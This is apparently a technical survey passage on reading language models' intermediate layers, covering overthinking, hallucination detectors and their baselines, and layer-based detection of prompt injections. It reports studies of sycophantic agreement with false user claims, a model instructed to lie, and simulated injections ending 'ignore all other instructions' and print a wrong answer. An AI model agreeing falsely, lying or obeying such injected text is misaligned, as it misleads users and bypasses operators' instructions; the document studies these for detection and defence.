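Halawi and colleagues used a toy task, sorting words into plants, sports and animals, to find the attention heads responsible. They scored each head in GPT-J by how strongly it attends to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Setting the outputs of the top five heads to zero, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. Zeroing the top five also lowered accuracy with correct labels by about 1.3 points on average, though some datasets lost more, such as 6 points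 on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset.

### Three explanations for a lost lead

A right answer that leads and then loses has at least three possible explanations:

- **Override:** The model worked out the answer to this particular question, and later layers replaced it.
- **Lens bias:** The lens favours that option at the middle layers on every prompt, as the logit lens favours some tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B.
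- **Default:** The middle layers hold an answer that the model favours for this kind of prompt whatever the question is, and this time it happened to be right.

The last two are easy to miss when an analyst looks only at wrong outputs. If the middle layers favour "True" on every prompt, then whenever the model wrongly answers "False", the right answer will appear to lead in the middle layers and then lose in the late ones.

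The control is to apply the lens at the same layers to matched prompts for which the other option is right. If the late layers override an earlier answer, the middle layers should favour whichever option is right. If the lens is biased or the model favours A by default, the middle layers favour A on both sets of prompts. Suppose A's margin over B at layer 16 averages 1.0 where A is right and 0.6 where B is right. The midpoint, 0.8, is a preference for A regardless of the question, and the question shifts the margin by only 0.2 in either direction.

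This control doesn't show whether a preference comes from a biased lens or from the model's default answer. Repeating it with the tuned lens, which is less biased, can help, because a preference that persists is more likely to come from the model. To show that particular late components replaced the answer, the analyst also has to disable them and check that A returns where A is right and B returns where B is right. If A returns everywhere, the intervention has only restored a default.

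Halawi and colleagues' experiment meets much of this standard. They balanced the labels and corrected for any label that the model favours throughout a dataset, so a constant bias can't explain the result. Belrose and colleagues later also found overthinking in other models, using the tuned lens.

Another test replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in the film-review task with "A" and "B". With wrong examples, the middle layers then did no better than chance, so their accuracy with the original labels had depended on what those words mean. This suggests that the middle layers hold the label a review would ordinarily get, and later layers apply the pattern in the examples. Whether the change is an error depends on what the user wants. If someone has deliberately redefined the labels, the model should follow the examples, and the answer at layer 16 is wrong.

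The pattern also depends on the prompt's wording. With wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell for ten of the 15 phrasings of the film-review prompt. Four didn't show the effect, and one gave poor results even with right labels.

### Sycophancy, lies and letter counts

Later studies looked for the same pattern in other wrong answers, with less complete controls. One such case is sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used prompts in which the user states a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" Pandey sorted the trials by whether the model agreed and measured the log-odds between its two possible replies at every layer. The average for trials with agreement was then subtracted from the average for the others:

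| Model | Largest difference | Difference at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1, at 73% of depth | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6, at 94% of depth | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9, at the last layer | 1.9 |

Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a sign that each model detects the error and then overrides it. The 70-billion-parameter model has no such peak, and Pandey suggests that its override is spread over many layers.

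However, the difference compares two groups of trials rather than following one answer through the layers. Suppose the margin for disagreeing is +12 in one group and −8 in the other at layer 19, then shrinks to +5 and −4 by the last layer. The difference falls from 20 to 9, much as in Gemma, although neither group's leading reply has changed. If the model detected the error in both groups but overrode that detection in only one, the groups should look alike in the middle layers and separate in the late ones. That would look more like the Llama curve than the Gemma one, assuming the log-odds compare the same two replies in every trial. Plotting the sycophantic trials separately, alongside prompts in which the user is right, would be a better test.

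Pandey's intervention is more informative. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 208 attention heads were among the most sensitive to falsehood both when the model judged a statement and when a user asserted something wrong. Silencing them raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore help Gemma disagree with users, but the result doesn't show that the heads had detected the error in the 28% of cases where the intact model agreed. The effect was reversed in Qwen3-8B, which agreed with the user every time when intact. Silencing the corresponding heads there reduced sycophancy by 61 points.

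When a prompt tells the model to lie, the right answer and the lie can appear at different token positions. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to give a false one-word answer about the capital of Australia. Chat software inserts several template tokens between the question and the reply to mark whose turn it is. At the question mark, the late layers favoured the correct answer, "Canberra". At one of the template tokens, their predictions were split among "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model then answered "Melbourne".

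At each of these earlier positions, the last layer replaced the city with the next template token. That prediction is correct because the template token does come next, but an analyst could mistake the change for suppression. Candidate answers also appeared before the reply when the model was telling the truth, and the readouts come from single prompts, so they are weak evidence about lying.

The interventions, averaged over 200 prompts, provide stronger evidence. Huan and colleagues disabled the feed-forward blocks at the template tokens, five layers at a time. In roughly the first 15 layers, this made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. Disabling the blocks had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth. On questions that the model normally answers correctly, removing 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of its ordinary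 factual errors. This is good evidence that the model can still produce the right answer when told to lie.

In letter counting, a default answer can look like suppression. Datta and colleagues asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time. Yet a linear classifier trained on the hidden state at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. The classifier's accuracy was lower at the position where the model has to answer.

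They then tracked the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew mostly in the last two layers, by about 4 points in the second-to-last feed-forward block, 9 in the last attention block and 8 in the last feed-forward block. They conclude that these components suppress the right count.

The curve covers only about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive at the end. If early readouts give neither number much probability, the gap also starts near zero and has to grow somewhere in between. A component that raises the probability of "1" on every prompt would produce the same curve. Repeating the measurement on words that contain the letter once, where "1" is correct, would show whether the late layers suppress correct answers or just favour "1".

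The classifier doesn't settle the question either, because it can find the right count even when the unembedding matrix can't decode it, in which case that count never led. But one patching result points towards suppression. Datta and colleagues copied the output of one last-layer head from a prompt with one count into a prompt with a different count. This lowered the model's preference for the first count instead of raising it as expected.

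### Early exit and layer contrast

The simplest use of an earlier answer is early exit, which takes the output from an intermediate layer and skips the remaining layers. Its usual purpose is speed, but Halawi and colleagues found that it can also raise accuracy. Exiting GPT-J after layer 16 raises accuracy by 10.3 points when all the labels in the prompt are wrong and lowers it by 1.5 points when they are right. Early exit therefore raises average accuracy only if more than 1.5 / (10.3 + 1.5), or about 13%, of prompts have entirely wrong labels, which is likely in few applications. Someone who knew which prompts were misleading could exit early on those alone, but they could also correct the labels.

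The DoLa method (Chuang et al., 2023) is based on the opposite assumption, that the late layers add factual knowledge. At each generated token, it subtracts an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's, which favours words that gained probability late. Suppose the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.4 between the two layers while a wrong one stays at 0.5. The right answer then scores 0.69 and the wrong one 0, so the right answer ranks first.

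The same subtraction does harm when the right answer leads early and then loses. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while the wrong answer's rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the subtraction doubles the wrong answer's final lead from 0.41 to 0.81 logits. Ranade also cites a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in which DoLa lowered Mistral-7B's combined score for truth and informativeness from 53.8 to 42.9.

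### Letting the trajectory choose the correction

Ranade argues that no fixed rule can work, because the most reliable layer differs between questions. TRACE therefore scores every candidate answer at every layer and then chooses one of three corrections:

- **A single sharp layer.** If the candidates' relative scores change in several independent ways across the layers, TRACE takes the ranking from the layer with the highest ratio of margin to entropy. It does this only if the last layer is uncertain and a middle layer has a much larger margin.
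- **A mixture.** If the scores change along essentially one dimension, a number computed from the model's weights decides between the other two corrections. The mixture moves the final scores towards a summary of several layers, or away from it.
- **The earliest state.** The last option uses the readout of the initial token vectors when the final layer gives every candidate a low score.

Ranade tested TRACE with the same settings on 15 models and three benchmarks. The share of questions on which a true candidate scored highest rose in all 45 combinations, by 1.0 to 47.2 points, with an average of 12.3. The method took an average of 2.3 times as long as an ordinary run, and it needs a list of candidate answers.

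The third correction raises doubts about where these gains come from. The initial token vectors carry no context, so their readouts cannot depend on the question. If choosing answers from these readouts raises accuracy, the true and false candidates must differ in wording. TRACE excludes these readouts from its search for a sharp layer but uses them as the fallback for six of the 15 models.

One of the six, Phi-4-Reasoning, improved from 26% to 56% on summaries from the HaluEval benchmark, which pairs each true summary with a false one. Guessing should therefore score about 50%. The starting score of 26% suggests that the scoring was biased towards some feature of the false summaries, such as their length or phrasing. Reducing that bias would raise accuracy even if the middle layers contained no better information about the facts. Scoring the same summaries with a different source document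 would show how much of the gain remains.

One of Ranade's examples has a similar problem. In Qwen3-14B, the true answer to a TruthfulQA question leads from layer 0 to layer 39 and falls behind only at the last layer. The lead at layer 0 can't depend on the question, so part of the later lead may not depend on it either.

An average gain can also hide answers that changed from right to wrong. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on HaluEval's questions rose from 86.4% to 87.4%, a net gain of five answers out of 500. That could be five corrections and no new errors, or 40 corrections and 35 new errors.

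Sakib and colleagues report both kinds of change for their steering method. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries recorded each of 16 diseases. Each summary appeared once with the patient described as male and once as female. Gender was irrelevant to these diagnoses, but changing it altered the answer for 10–54% of the documents, depending on the disease. The method compares the margin at an early layer, chosen separately for each document, with the margin at the last layer:

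| Trajectory | Action |
|---|---|
| The same answer leads at both layers, and its margin grows by more than 0.5 | Push the output towards that answer |
| "Yes" leads at both, and its margin grows by less or shrinks | Push the output towards "No" |
| "No" leads at both, and its margin grows by less or shrinks | Leave the output alone |
| Different answers lead at the two layers | Leave the output alone |

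The push, a change to the two answers' logits, is proportional to the early margin.

When the leading answer changed between the two layers, right and wrong outputs had indistinguishable trajectories. In these documents, the change was therefore no reason to trust either the early or the late answer, and the method leaves these outputs unchanged.

The errors that the push corrects when the margin grows usually arise after the model has processed the prompt. In most of these cases, the readout at the end of the prompt favoured the right answer, but the generated text gave the wrong one. The push makes the text more likely to match the readout, so these corrections don't reverse a change between layers.

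The method corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the right answers wrong. Because right answers far outnumbered errors, this meant about 390 corrections and 190 new errors. Applying the push to every document, whatever its trajectory, raised the share of correct "Yes" answers that became wrong from 0.1% to 6.4%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the method corrected 34.5% of errors but made 4.9% of right answers wrong.

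The share of documents whose answer depended on the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. For hypertension, the worst case, it fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. It rose by about 3.5 points for hypertriglyceridaemia and venous insufficiency, the two diseases for which new errors most outnumbered corrections.

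## Classifying answers as correct or hallucinated

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false, or that the source text given to the model doesn't support. One answer's trajectory rarely shows whether it is true. But the trajectories of correct and hallucinated answers may differ on average, and a small classifier can learn that difference from a few thousand labelled examples while the language model stays unchanged. Published detectors of this kind often reach an AUROC of 0.8 to 0.9. Judging whether they would do as well in use depends largely on knowing where the answers came from and how simpler detectors score on the same data.

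### The procedure

```
for each question:
    answer = the model's own answer
    label  = 1 if the answer is wrong, else 0
    states = run_and_store(model, question + answer)
    for l in 1 ... L:
        feature[l] = average entropy of readout[l] over the
                     positions that predict the answer's tokens
put 80% of the questions in the training set, the rest in the test set
train the classifier on the training set's features and labels
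compute the AUROC on the test set
```

Measuring entropy at every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 numbers per answer. An analyst can replace entropy with the answer's rank or probability, or combine several measures. Because the list is short, a simple classifier is usually enough, such as logistic regression, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or a small neural network.

The classifier needs the same number of inputs for every answer, though answers differ in length. We can either read only the position that predicts the first token or average over all the answer's positions, as above. The average depends on length, because predictable later tokens dilute an uncertain first one.

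Labels can distort the result even more. Many studies score an answer by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and count it as wrong if it scores below 0.3. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 against the reference "Paris", so this correct answer would be labeled a hallucination because it is a full sentence. For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), human annotators checked 200 answers by Mistral-7B, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. The judge's agreement score with the annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE. On one question set, switching from ROUGE's labels to the judge's lowered the AUROC of a perplexity-based detector from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

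The test set also has to contain different questions from the training set, not just different answers. If the two sets contain different wordings of the same question, the classifier can do well by recognising the question.

### Wrong answers to known facts

A model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for such cases with more than 30,000 prompts, which asked for each fact in up to four wordings. They counted a fact as known if Llama-2-7B-chat answered one wording correctly and another wrongly. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first ten tokens.

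In one example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied "not clear from the provided biographical information". The correct completion is good evidence that the model has the fact, although a correct completion could be a lucky guess for facts with few possible values, such as a country's continent.

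Jiang and colleagues then tracked the probability of each answer's first token through the 32 layers. When the answer was right, this probability stayed near zero in the early layers, rose steeply around layer 20 and remained high. When the answer was wrong, the token already had some probability in the earliest layers under the tuned lens, and that probability did not rise steeply. Under the logit lens, the wrong token appeared only in the last two layers, usually with a probability that was not very high.

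At the layer where it did best, the right answer ranked first in 31% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 78% of the runs that ended in the right one. Most of the errors therefore look like failed recall rather than overthinking.

For the classifier, they used the probability curve of whatever token the model had produced, so the detector doesn't need to know the right answer. A linear support vector machine, which separates two groups by a weighted sum of the inputs, reached these accuracies:

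| Model | Logit-lens curve | Tuned-lens curve | Both curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 83.9% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84.9% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.4% | 76.4% | 82.2% |

The headline figure of 88% comes from the first row. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common wrong answers were in the test set. If 80% of the answers were wrong, a detector that flagged everything would be 80% accurate. The study also has no baseline that uses only the final probability. Since wrong answers tended to end with a lower probability, the final probability alone might account for much of the result.

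Another weakness is that Jiang and colleagues assigned curves to the training and test sets at random, so different wordings of one fact, with the same answer token, could appear in both sets.

The early probability of wrong answers may also partly reflect how common their first word is. Of about 200 errors sorted by hand, just over half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies, which often begin with a common word like "not". The tuned lens tends to rank common words highly in early layers whatever the prompt. Repeating the test only on errors that name a wrong person, place or thing would remove most of this effect.

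### TriLens on four question sets

Yang and colleagues report higher scores on more data with TriLens, which measures three entropies per layer. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which give 84, 96 and 126 entropies per answer, respectively. They drew 10,000 examples from each of four English question sets, half of them hallucinated, and kept related examples on the same side of an 80/20 split. A neural network with three small hidden layers turned the entropies into a score, and they averaged the results over five random seeds.

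Their strongest competitor overall was the ICR Probe, which computes one number per layer from how the residual stream changes and uses the same type of network. SAPLMA, from 2023, trains a classifier on the hidden states themselves. The table gives the AUROC of each:

| Model | Method | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriLens | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.911 |
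| | ICR Probe | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.812 | 0.741 | 0.833 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriLens | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.810 |
| | ICR Probe | 0.808 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.775 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.773 | 0.702 | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriLens | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.886 |
| | ICR Probe | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.777 | 0.759 |

TriLens had a higher AUROC than the ICR Probe in all 12 combinations, by 0.121 on average. It had the best score in 11 of them. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.830 and TriLens scored 0.810.

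Yang and colleagues also trained the network on parts of the feature list. These are the averages over the 12 combinations:

| Features | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the residual stream | 0.868 |
| Residual stream and feed-forward blocks | 0.893 |
| Residual stream and attention blocks | 0.897 |
| All three | 0.910 |

The residual stream alone therefore gives about two thirds of the gain over the ICR Probe, which averages 0.788. The attention entropies were more useful in Gemma and the feed-forward entropies in Llama. Adding a measure of how much the two blocks' readouts disagree raised the average by only 0.001.

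Extra inputs can help a classifier even if they contain little new information, so a control experiment compressed the three entropies per layer to one number. The average score was 0.853, compared with 0.817 for residual-stream entropy alone, so the block entropies do add information. In these control runs, however, the full list scored 0.869 with a neural network, which is below the 0.878 it reached with logistic regression and four points below the main result. The four-point gap is unexplained and about as large as the contribution of the block entropies, so only comparisons within the same set of runs are reliable.

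Replacing the entropies in TriLens with the divergence between each layer's readout and the final layer's, which DoLa uses to choose a layer, lowered the average score across the four question sets from 0.914 to 0.844. Using the entropies and the divergence together changed the TriLens average by less than 0.001.

The most informative layer varied widely between datasets. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, it was the last or second-to-last layer in all three models. On HaluEval and SQuAD2, it was always earlier, and in Gemma it was the second or third of 42 layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that models bring in knowledge at different depths, but the words in the answers are a more likely source of the difference, because the hidden state at the second layer has had little processing beyond the input token.

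### Answers the model did not write

The wrong answers in *HaluEval* (2023) differ from the right ones in an obvious way. ChatGPT wrote them to be false, and a filter kept the ones that were hardest to recognise. A model tested on this set reads a ready-made answer, a procedure called teacher forcing. Its hidden states can show how it processes that text, but not whether it was about to make a mistake of its own.

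*Chainpoll* (2023) found that the false answers in HaluEval's question set averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Labeling every answer of 25 characters or more a hallucination would therefore give an AUROC of 0.925. TriLens, which has access to every layer, scores 0.905 to 0.928 on the same question set.

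This doesn't prove that TriLens detects length, since its inputs are entropies. But length and wording affect entropy, and none of the six baselines uses the text alone. Training a classifier on the same split, using only the text of the question and answer, would show how much of the 0.91 score requires access to the model.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detectors. Their own detector, DRIFT, trains a classifier on the differences between hidden states at four layers. With Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

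They also report that a text-similarity score reaches 0.98 on HaluEval without using the model. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the score compares answers with the reference, which a real detector wouldn't have, while the 25-character rule needs only the answer.

Even a "live-generated" dataset may not contain the tested model's own answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use this term for HaluBench and RAGTruth, where a model responded freely and someone labelled the response afterwards. But HaluBench has one fixed set of 500 labels for all 12 tested models, so those models were probably given responses that other models had generated.

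| Study | Who wrote the answers | How they got their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | The tested model | Right word within ten tokens |
| *LLM Microscope* | The tested model | Exact match or GPT-4o; answer letter for multiple choice |
| Yang and colleagues, HaluEval and SQuAD2 | Ready-made | Supplied with the question set |
| Yang and colleagues, HotpotQA and TriviaQA | Unclear; the paper mentions a fixed preprocessing pipeline | Set by that pipeline |
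| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluBench and RAGTruth | Probably other models | Automated judge or human experts |

Ready-made answers are a reasonable test for a detector that will check text from another source. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) deliberately has three models score responses that they may not have generated. Such a detector measures how improbable the text is under the model scoring it. A test of whether a detector can warn users about a model's own mistakes has to use answers generated by that model.

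### Detecting a model's own errors

*LLM Microscope* does use the models' own answers. Six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters answered TriviaQA questions in a word or phrase and MMLU questions with a letter. A random forest then received four measures from every layer's readout: the entropy, the output token's rank, its negative log-probability, and whether it was among the most probable tokens. For comparison, another forest received the hidden state from the best single layer, and the models also rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

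| Detector | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU AUROC | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens measures, all layers | 0.810 | 76.5% | 0.805 | 72.6% |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.675 | 74.3% | 0.700 | 73.8% |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.641 | 69.4% | 0.567 | 61.6% |
| Always the more common label | 0.500 | 63.0% | 0.500 | 62.1% |

An AUROC of about 0.81 on a model's own answers is a more realistic guide to performance than the HaluEval scores. That level of performance is still useful, and clearly better than asking the model how confident it is. The accuracy figures are less impressive, since the lens measures classified 77.4% of Gemma-2-9B's TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 73.5% for labeling every answer correct.

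The comparison with hidden states is harder to interpret because the lens measures have a much higher AUROC on MMLU but a slightly lower accuracy. This is possibly because the hidden-state AUROCs were computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of graded scores, which would make them too low. Several of them are close to what yes-or-no predictions would give. The hidden-state classifier also used one layer at the first answer token, while the lens classifier used every layer.

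### What a detector has to beat

Four baselines help to interpret a detector's AUROC:

| Baseline | What it means if the baseline does as well |
|---|---|
| Probability or entropy at the last layer | The earlier layers aren't needed. |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | The lens gives a shorter feature list, but no extra accuracy. |
| Classifier that sees only the question and answer | The detector doesn't need access to the model. |
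| Answer length | The detector may be measuring how much the model wrote. |

Baselines should be run on the same answers as the new detector, because baseline scores vary greatly between studies. SAPLMA scored 0.73 to 0.81 on HaluEval in the TriLens experiments and 0.54 in those of Hussain and Kantarcioglu. A new detector that beats a published score may have been tested on easier data.

The last-layer baseline that needs the least compute is the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, which *The First Token Knows* (2026) measures in a single ordinary run. Baselines like this fail on confident mistakes. *Lowest Span Confidence* defines these as hallucinations with a perplexity no higher than that of the typical correct response, and all the confidence-based methods it tested had low recall on them. A trajectory would be most valuable for these answers, so a useful test is to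 compute the AUROC only on answers to which the model gave a high final probability.

Length needs its own baseline because longer answers tend to be wrong more often, and a user can count words without access to the model's internals. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. The relationship may be real rather than an artefact. If each sentence has an independent 10% chance of containing an error, a ten-sentence answer has a 65% chance of containing at least one.

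In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and another grouping of the data raised it to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* likewise found that simple length measures can match semantic entropy.

Computing the AUROC separately for answers of similar length helps control for length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for four equal-sized groups and found values of 0.955 to 0.980, so length can't explain most of that detector's performance. The control is incomplete because answers in the longest group still range from 174 to 854 characters. Among the longest tenth of all answers, the AUROC was 0.865, but this estimate is highly uncertain because it is based on only 31 answers.

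Another way to test for the influence of length is to check whether the detector's score still varies with length among equally correct answers. In *The First Token Knows*, controlling for correctness almost eliminated the correlation between first-token confidence and length on one question set. On TriviaQA, the correlation weakened only from −0.23 to −0.18 for Llama and from −0.25 to −0.17 for Mistral, so some of the score's apparent performance there may come from length.

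### What the earlier layers add to the last one

The results from TriLens allow a rough comparison between a single layer and the whole trajectory. The table uses only the entropy of the residual stream, averaged over the three models:

| Question set | Best single layer | All layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.687 | 0.866 | 0.179 |
| SQuAD2 | 0.745 | 0.892 | 0.147 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.891 | 0.087 |
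| TriviaQA | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.037 |

The trajectory adds most on the two question sets with supplied labels and least on TriviaQA, where the best single layer is the last or second-to-last. The large differences are easier to explain if the early layers mainly help the classifier recognise how someone wrote the false answers. If the differences came from the model's uncertainty about facts, they would have no obvious reason to shrink on ordinary trivia questions.

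The comparison slightly favours the trajectory, because a trained network processes the entropies of all the layers, while the single layer's entropy is used directly as the score. A network trained on one layer could learn, for example, that both very low and very high entropy suggest a hallucination. A better test would train the same kind of network twice, once on the last layer and once on all layers, and report how much the difference varies across questions.

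*LLM Microscope* comes closer to that test. It trained one classifier on the last layer's measures and another on those of all the earlier layers. The earlier-layer classifier did better in all six models, and about as well as one that used every layer. Last-layer entropy was still among the most useful features of the all-layer classifier, which is possible because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. The second-to-last layer may substitute well for the last, and the earlier layers provide many more measures to combine. Testing the classifier on only the first half of the network would reveal more about the middle layers.

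A related dispute concerns written reasoning, where entropy is tracked across steps instead of layers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) kept the 73.7% of solutions whose entropy fell at every step, which raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Keeping the same share of solutions, but choosing those with the lowest final entropy, raised it by only 2.2 points. The paper concludes that the shape of the entropy trajectory is more informative than its final value.

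Cochran didn't reproduce this part of the result. Final entropy had a higher AUROC than the yes-or-no measure of shape in all eight combinations of model and test. It beat a count of the steps at which entropy rose in seven of the eight. Part of its advantage came from the labels, because the same five sampled answers determined both the final entropy and the answer marked right or wrong. When Cochran marked the answer in the written solution instead, the AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698 in the one case tested, while that of the count of rises stayed at 0.660.

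Tracking a few numbers such as entropy, instead of full hidden states, makes a detector simpler but may discard useful information. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), hidden states from the end of the reasoning predicted whether the final answer was correct with an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for states from the first two steps. The late states predicted correctness clearly better than the number of steps did, and also better than a classifier given the entropy, the top probability and the rank of the token that introduces the answer.

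### New question sets and new models

To test whether TriLens works on questions unlike its training data, Yang and colleagues trained it on each question set and tested it on the other three. The average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.907 when training and test questions came from the same set. In the same transfer test, the ICR Probe averaged 0.738 and SAPLMA averaged 0.678. A single classifier trained on all four sets reached 0.895.

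These are good results, but all four sets contain short English questions and answers. If false answers are longer or more unusual in several of them, a detector that relies on those differences will transfer too. A harder test would be to train on HaluEval's ready-made answers and evaluate on answers the model wrote itself.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT transferred much worse. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its AUROC averaged 0.504 across the 30 pairs, no better than guessing. The best pair was HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.725. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to the two datasets having the same format, although they classify HaluEval as ready-made and HaluBench as live-generated. DRIFT scored only 0.640 here even when trained and tested on HaluEval, far below the 0.96 in their main results, so the two experiments must have used different set-ups.

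The number of features may explain part of the contrast with TriLens. DRIFT has 49,164 features for Llama-3.3-70B, and most of the datasets have only about 400 training examples. With so many features, a classifier can easily find patterns that exist only in its training data. TriLens has at most 126 features and 8,000 training examples. The study's poor results don't apply directly to layer-wise entropy, because the study didn't include TriLens.

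RAGTruth, where the answers have to follow a supplied document, was the hardest of the six datasets. Most of the 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only about 100 test answers. In the text, this range covers every method, but the results table gives 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary over ten sampled answers.

Moving a detector to a different model is harder still. A TriLens classifier for Qwen2.5-7B takes 84 numbers as input, so it can't use the 126 from Gemma-2-9B. Rescaling the trajectories to the same depth would solve that problem, but Ali and colleagues found that entropy profiles differ enough between model families to tell the families apart. A level of entropy that signals an error in one family may be normal in another. The studies covered here trained a separate classifier for each model, and with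 DRIFT the results on HaluBench ranged from 0.774 to 0.915 across the 12 models. Using such a detector on a new model will therefore probably require collecting and labeling that model's answers first.

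## Detecting prompt injections, jailbreaks and memorised test questions

The measurements used in the previous section to assess a model's answers can also classify its inputs, because an attack hidden in a prompt, or a test question that was in the training data, may change how the answer forms across the layers. Most of these checks need only the prompt, so an operator can run them before the model writes anything.

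### Prompt injections as outliers

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text the model processes, such as an email or a web page. Belrose and colleagues simulated prompt injections on nine multiple-choice tasks with Pythia-12B. The injected version of each prompt ended with an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

For every prompt, the method records the tuned lens's log-probability for each possible answer at each layer. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so a question with four options gives 144 numbers, which the method treats as one point in 144-dimensional space. For questions with two options, it uses the difference between the two log-probabilities.

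They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to clean prompts only. An isolation forest splits the data at random values until every point is alone, and treats points that need few splits as unusual. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Neither method needs examples of attacks, so in principle both could flag new ones.

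As a baseline without a lens, Belrose and colleagues measured how far a prompt's middle-layer hidden state lies from those of clean prompts. The table gives AUROCs, with the local outlier factor as the detector for both lenses:

| Task | Accuracy, clean → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
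| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC-TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens is almost perfect on five tasks, but so is the baseline, which also does better on MC-TACO and SciQ. The tuned lens trajectory is clearly better only on ARC-Challenge. The attack therefore has a strong effect on the model's internal state, but it can usually be detected without a lens. The gap between the two lenses depends on the outlier detector. With an isolation forest, the logit lens scores 0.78 to 0.95 on the same five tasks.

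Belrose and colleagues note that detection was nearly perfect where the attack pushed accuracy well below chance. SST-2 doesn't fit this pattern, since its 49% accuracy is about chance with two options.

The main weakness is that every injected prompt ends with the same kind of sentence and no clean prompt does. A detector fitted on prompts of one fixed format might also flag a harmless addition, such as a request to answer in one word. Adding such sentences to clean prompts and counting the false alarms would show whether the detector responds to the attack or only to the change of format.

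### Injection detectors since 2023

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on larger models. They restricted the tuned lens's matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction, which made the lens small enough to train for Llama-3.3-70B. On the five easy tasks, the average AUROC was 0.997 at every model size. The knowledge questions remained hard. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the trained lens scored 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens.

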